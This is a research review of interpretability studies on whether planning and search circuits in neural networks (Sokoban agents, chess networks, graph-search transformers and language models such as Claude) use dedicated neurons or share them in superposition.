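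Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. A year earlier, much the same team (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no probe for a plan's value and no sign of several plans represented at once. The later paper shows competing partial paths and a way of choosing between them. The network therefore seems to perform a simple kind of search, though it evaluates candidates much more crudely than a chess program.

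The search continues through most of a level. The 2024 paper found that the network sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, which gives it time to improve its plan. Its decoded plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these cycles, but it also improved by 0.60 points per step at other times. In the 2025 tests, extra time helped most on hard levels, where six steps of waiting raised the solve rate from 42.8% to 49.7%, compared with a rise from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels.

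The search is always active somewhere on the board, but many squares are never part of any route, so most path channels should be inactive there. Because the network applies the same weights to every square, another function could in principle use these channels on squares that the plan doesn't cross. The capacity formulas for such a network should probably use how often the search is active at a given square, which is much lower than how often it is active anywhere on the board.

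On boards much larger than those used in training, the network's activation along a path fades after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve one 40 × 40 level, but at 1.4 it got stuck in a loop and its other activations became chaotic. Competition between directions makes the choice at each square clearer, but nothing restores the path's activation to a fixed level as the path grows. Noise from shared neurons would probably disrupt a plan like this easily.

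Recurrence seems to save the network from learning the same step repeatedly. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban agents with about equal compute budgets. Recurrent agents did best with two to four layers, while agents without recurrence benefited from more. The best recurrent agent, with four layers, outperformed the best non-recurrent agent, with eight. This fits the argument that a feedforward network needs a new copy of the search step at each depth.

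### Channels with more than one use

Some path channels represent more than one thing. One represents planned downward pushes of boxes together with the agent's moves in the other three directions. The channel that outputs "move right" also represents future box moves. Another responds strongly to targets and more weakly, with the opposite sign, to squares that boxes will cross. Parts of the plan therefore share channels with one another, with the output and with the map of the level.

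This doesn't establish superposition, since a channel that combines several directions may simply compute something that needs all of them. But the channels could also carry more than their labels describe. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activation from 17 simple features of the board and the future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66 for the box-movement channels, so the features explain less than half the variance (0.66² ≈ 0.44) even in these relatively clear channels. For combined paths, the correlation was 0.48. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds, because their on-off features can't capture a plan that develops gradually or a route that the network later rejects. The unexplained part could be more detail about the plan or something unrelated to it.

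The same structure appeared in four other training runs, where an automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels per network. The method accepted only channels that predicted future moves very well. The consistency across runs supports the proposed mechanism, but the method leaves out channels that mix a plan with a lot of other information, so it can't show how common those mixed channels are.

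### Look-ahead in chess

Chess networks have to recognise many more kinds of situation than a Sokoban network does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that chooses a move in one pass, without an external tree search. They used puzzles in which the best move is hard to find without looking ahead. Replacing activations at the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. They also traced part of the look-ahead to specific attention heads.

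Jenner and colleagues didn't give a precise mechanism for the look-ahead or test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The look-ahead behaviour varied greatly between positions, but the mechanisms were similar at different look-ahead depths.

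*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the earlier tests to "forgotten" puzzles and concluded that learned priors override the look-ahead. A search may therefore run even when it doesn't determine the move. If so, counting how often a network plays as if it had searched would underestimate how often the search runs, which is what matters for interference.

The best evidence about individual neurons in BT4, a different Leela network, comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced the network's layers with sparse approximations, in which only a few learned features are active at each square. Three chess players then rated how consistently a feature or neuron responded to the same kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features that approximated the layers of neurons scored 4.15 on average, while the original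 neurons scored 2.05. So single neurons in BT4 are hard to interpret, unlike the Sokoban channels.

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the distinct features in them. When the network strongly preferred one move, they shared only about three features, or 1.63%. The overlap was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves used the same piece. Features for one move affected one another much more than they affected features for the other move.

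The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, with different features for each. But different features can use the same neurons, and Lin and colleagues didn't measure the overlap. The low ratings of individual neurons make sharing plausible but don't prove it, since mixed neurons can also result from perpendicular features that aren't aligned with the neurons.

In one position, Lin and colleagues traced a bishop's control of a square to features in layers 1, 7 and 8. Blocking the bishop's contribution to all three reduced the probability of the checkmating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. A stronger intervention on the same features reduced it to 0.7%. They call the spread of one function over several layers cross-layer superposition, which is different from several functions sharing neurons. In experiments, removing one part of a search distributed this way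 may have little effect even if the search depends heavily on all the parts together.

### Trees, graphs and mazes

The steps of a search are easier to follow in simpler puzzles, although we learn less about neurons from the networks that solve them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. The network first gathers the two ends of each edge at one position. Then it starts at the goal and moves up one level of the tree per layer. If the path is too long for the available layers, it also works upwards from several other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If that isn't enough, it makes an informed guess.

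Each layer of this transformer has only one attention head, so the search has to use that head to move information between positions. Finding the search there is therefore weak evidence about whether it would have its own head in a larger model. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of problem in one-layer transformers that write out their steps. These transformers can write a longer chain of reasoning instead of using more layers, so they use the same weights for every step.

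*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found a more parallel method in transformers trained on general graphs. The activations for each node store the set of nodes reachable from it, and the layers merge these sets. If every node's set covers four steps, merging it with the sets of the nodes it contains can extend it to eight. Search depth can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. As in a continuous chain of thought, one vector holds many possible destinations, but here every node has such a vector and the whole search takes a single forward pass.

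The transformers still struggled on larger graphs, even when the models had more parameters or could write out intermediate steps. Crowding in the stored sets could contribute, since each vector has to hold more nodes as the graph grows, but it is probably not the main cause because larger models should have relieved it.

A network may also lack a search because it was trained on the wrong examples. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs with diameters up to 3^L, so three layers are enough for a diameter of 27. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the general algorithm, while graphs with larger diameters push it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. Standard transformers also learned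 the algorithm when the training graphs stayed within their limit. The type of graph matters too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on separate chains. A network's failure to learn a search therefore isn't evidence that one couldn't fit.

Studies of models trained on mazes have also found specialised attention heads. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Nolte and colleagues found heads that follow the connections between neighbouring squares, and maze layouts stored in the activations of a single token. Spies and colleagues found that such models could reason with more active features than they had in training. This suggests the models had some spare capacity, since a representation already at its limit should have broken down.

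The clearest examples of dedicated neurons are in an eight-layer transformer that Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. A small set of neurons in its last layer each detect when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell, and promote that digit. These neurons check for forced moves, which could be part of a search, but they don't perform a search themselves.

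At most steps, a given one of the 81 cells won't have just become solvable, so each neuron is probably rarely needed. The capacity formulas would favour sharing neurons between these circuits if space were scarce. The circuits have separate neurons anyway, which suggests that the network had enough room or that this solution was easier to learn. A search could have its own neurons for the same reasons, rather than because it is always active.

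### What single-task training leaves open

The main objection to inferring dedicated capacity from these networks is that they do only one task. Nearly everything a Sokoban network computes helps to solve the level, so few unrelated circuits compete with its planner. Even if its planning channels were used only for planning, this wouldn't show that they would stay separate in a network with thousands of other functions.

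The Sokoban network is also very narrow. In the rotation tests, sharing worked reliably only for up to about 0.004 × (D/d)² circuits. If each circuit used just one of the 32 channels in a layer (D = 32, d = 1), the limit would be about four circuits, fewer than the 32 that would fit without sharing. The formula comes from a different kind of network, so this is only a rough guide, but the Sokoban network would probably have gained little from computation in superposition, whatever its planner did.

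A network trained on one task can still need many functions. A strong chess player has to recognise forks, pins, mating patterns and many other situations, most of them rare. These can compete for neurons just as separate tasks can. The Sokoban network has legible channels while Leela has mixed neurons, which is what we would expect if having more rare functions encourages sharing. But the two networks also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

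Researchers may also have chosen networks and components that were easy to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this problem by inspecting every channel, including the 21 they couldn't label, but they had selected the network partly because it was small enough to analyse. Researchers are also more likely to notice attention heads that follow an obvious pattern than planning spread across many heads.

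Testing whether a planner shares neurons with other tasks would require a network that learns both to plan and to perform many small, unrelated tasks, too many for each to have its own neurons. Researchers could then replace the activations of one plan with those of another, keep the input to an unrelated task fixed, and measure whether the network's answer to that task becomes less accurate. Changing the plan should change the error if the planner shares neurons with the task, but have almost no effect if the planner has its own. The reverse test would measure whether activity in the other tasks makes the planner choose worse moves.

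Researchers can't answer this from existing ablations, which measure only how well the network plays its one game. In the new experiment, they would also have to check that the shared neurons compute different things for the planner and the other task, to rule out that the neurons compute a step both use.

Varying how often the network has to plan would test whether the planner has dedicated neurons because it is constantly active. According to the capacity formulas, the planner should share fewer neurons with other tasks as planning becomes more frequent. If it kept its own neurons even when it was rarely needed, they would need an explanation other than interference.

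## Language models: always-active features and planning

A general language model handles grammar, arithmetic, many languages and a vast number of facts in the same layers, so sharing neurons would help it far more than it would help a network that only plays Sokoban. Language models are also much harder to analyze. The evidence about search in these models is indirect and comes from features active on a large share of inputs, plans that researchers have found and altered, and measurements of how circuits use neurons and activation vectors.

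### Features that are active on many inputs

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few of them for each token. Its units, called latents, often correspond to recognisable features of the text.

Some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, far more often than the method intends, and it was unclear whether they were real features or artifacts of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. At layer 25, they removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions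 of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The results were the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Together, they suggest that the density comes from a particular subspace of the model's activations.

That subspace is probably small. In another autoencoder for the same layer, one class of 21 dense latents makes up 20% of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. Many of them form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers roughly one dimension. Together, the dense latents would span between 50 and 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions, or 2% to 5%.

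Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful words | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | early layers |
| Context binding | the main idea at this point, which differs from text to text | middle layers |
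| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which adjust how certain the prediction is | studied at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | last layer |
| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | one pair of latents |

None of these six classes is a search, but they cover less than half of the dense latents, and the rest could include part of a search. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

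The context-binding latents come closest to what a search would need. In one text, a pair of them distinguished facts about a casino from the hunt for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations along such directions and had a language model judge which idea the continuation matched. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the continuation with passages from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when it compared it with passages from other texts. These directions may therefore work like registers that are always in use but hold different contents in different texts. A search could store its current candidate in such a register, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the model compares candidates there.

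The small dense subspace is consistent with the toy networks, where other features moved away from a feature that became more frequent. But it is weaker evidence for dedicated capacity than it seems, because rarer features may also have components in that subspace. It also shows only where the model stores frequent values, and the neurons that compute those values could still serve other circuits.

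### Planning a rhyme

Planning helps a model write a rhyming couplet, since the second line has to lead up to a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. These features then promoted wording that could lead to the rhyme, such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed them, the model used wording that led to "habit" instead.

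The researchers also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases and changed the rest of the line to fit. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

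One objection, raised in the description of a follow-up project on Manifund, a funding platform, is that Anthropic's evidence for planning in poetry comes from a single prompt. The tests on the 25 poems partly address this, since they show that the model will use a planned word in many contexts. But the researchers supplied those words, so the tests don't show how often the model chooses one on its own.

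Later work suggests that other language models also plan. *What’s the plan?* (2026) compares several models on measures of implicit planning and describes planning circuits that parallel Haiku's. As further evidence, it notes that when a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes an explanation that justifies that answer, so it must have represented the answer before writing the explanation.

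A third example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic paper that mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and finished the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the plan affected the model's choice of words before the end of the line.

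### A search or a stored choice

These experiments are good evidence that language models plan ahead, but a model can plan without searching. To search in the narrow sense, it would have to generate several endings, score them and choose one. The experiments revealed at most two candidates in Haiku, "rabbit" and "habit". "Habit" may have been there from the start, or the model may have produced it only after the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

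The model built a line around the injected word "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". This is some evidence against a search that keeps checking its plan, since a search that rechecked its target before using it should have rejected the word. But the injection might have been strong enough to override such a check, or the model might do all its evaluating before the line break. The experiments so far show that the model stores a target and works backwards from it, but they show much less about how it chose the target.

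An experiment on a simple decision has the same gap. Researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a series of earlier choices that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to repeat or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but by the end of the prompt the model strongly represented only the appropriate one. Swapping the representations of the two strategies reversed the model's choice. The model clearly represents its decision, but it could have reached that decision through a simple learned rule as easily as by comparing the two options.

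Even if a search chooses the rhymes, it may not be active often. In the earlier numerical example, sharing neurons was better for a circuit that is active on less than about 0.8% of inputs. Verse is a small part of what a language model reads and writes, so a circuit used only for rhymes could well fall below that figure. A circuit that also plans the endings of ordinary sentences would be active far more often. Whether sharing neurons is better therefore depends more on how general the planning circuit is than on how well it works on poems.

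### How many neurons a circuit uses

The studies of planning describe features, which can be spread over any number of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through individual neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice between the singular and plural verb, then let the top neurons work normally and fixed all the others at their average activation.

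Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they held those neurons constant and left the others alone, the preference almost disappeared. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000, so this circuit uses roughly one in 2,300. That agrees with Linsefors and Bushnaq's prediction that each circuit in a deep network should use only a small fraction of the neurons.

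A small circuit can still share all its neurons with others. The model has room for about 2,300 non-overlapping circuits of this size, and it probably performs more tasks than that, although many may have steps in common. Some neurons in the agreement circuit seem to have unrelated uses. An automatically written description of one links its positive activations to chemical production and its negative ones to French verbs such as "pourrait". These descriptions are rough, and a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, so they are only weak evidence that the circuit shares neurons.

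Other neurons had clearer roles. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer most of the 50 questions with the state instead of its capital. At least some reasoning steps therefore depend on neurons with consistent roles, although Arora and colleagues chose the 23 because they were easy to understand.

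The neurons most relevant to an always-active search may be the ones that Arora and colleagues excluded. They found 12 neurons, each in a different layer, that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions in the text. These neurons were always active and didn't seem to carry information about any particular task, so Arora and colleagues removed them by hand. This is reasonable in a study of state capitals, but the same filter would also remove the neurons of a search that ran on every input.

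Language models also reuse one circuit for several tasks that share a step, which requires no superposition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model uses them to compute 36 + 59, to predict times in a table of astronomical measurements, and to predict the year in a citation of a scientific journal. The citation was to volume 36, and the first volume would have appeared in a year ending in 0, so the year of volume 36 is 36 plus a year ending in 9. Replacing these features with those for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

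### Activation plateaus

The activation plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small are weak evidence that language models correct errors. The global-workspace paper contains a related test on a much larger model.

The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. They mixed the input vectors of the two names, A and B, as (1 − α) × B + α × A and varied α from 0 to 1, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the model, they nearly matched the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold.

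An error-correcting network would behave like this, but so would a network that only had to identify which country the sentence was about. The disturbance was also an ambiguous word, which is different from interference from other circuits. The sharp boundary developed once, in roughly the first third of the model, and then stayed about equally sharp, whereas a search in shared neurons would need to clean new values repeatedly as it computed them. Researchers could test for this by adding a small disturbance to an intermediate result at several depths and checking whether the next few layers remove it each time.

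Even a positive result would apply only to values from a fixed set, such as countries or chosen candidates, and not to graded scores.

### A workspace for many tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also examines whether different tasks pass their results through a common set of representations. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes exchange information through a shared workspace of limited capacity.

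The researchers look for the workspace with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations h affects the final layer's activations, at the same position and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

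In the middle layers, the workspace's directions together span most of the activation space, so the workspace isn't a small subspace that a model could set aside. Only about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

Many different circuits seem to use these directions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 first has to identify the spider. Exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such exchanges produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, the researchers made the same exchange, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that asked for different facts. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength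 of the exchange.

They also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The workspace can also carry a serial computation. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers.

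A search could use this workspace to hold its current candidate or its target and pass them from step to step, so it would share a means of communication with other tasks. The experiments don't show whether the neurons that extend and score the candidates would also be shared, because they measure directions in the activations, not which neurons each task uses. A search that is active on every input might also bypass the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed length, it breaks them at about the right point, but the lens shows no character count unless the model has to report the count or calculate with it.

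### Readable but unused

Conversely, a value can be easy to read but have no effect on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Replacing the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer when they asked for the language of the passage or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. A probe would have found "Spanish" in both cases, although only the questions depended on that representation.

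This is a serious problem for anyone using probes to look for a search, especially since even an untrained layer contains ANDs that a probe can read but no later layer uses. A probe might find a score for every candidate in a model that never compares them. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, and require an intervention with a measured change in behaviour for claims near the top. Results from sparse autoencoders need similar caution. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

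### Competition for the workspace

The workspace has room for only a few unrelated things. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the workspace at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. But with a list of 80 animals, the lens showed nearly all of them after the model had read only a few, probably because the model was representing the category and not each animal. A search over closely related candidates might fit easily, but the same result suggests that the model would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already considered.

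The researchers also tested whether models could do two things at once. A model could represent two concepts at the same position in a text, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while representing another concept. Of the results on language models, this comes closest to showing that a serial procedure and an unrelated task interfere with each other. The cause could be the workspace's limited capacity, the attention heads that move its contents between positions, or neurons that both tasks need. If shared neurons are the cause, the difficulty should depend on which two tasks the model combines and how many neurons their circuits share, even when the number of active directions stays the same.
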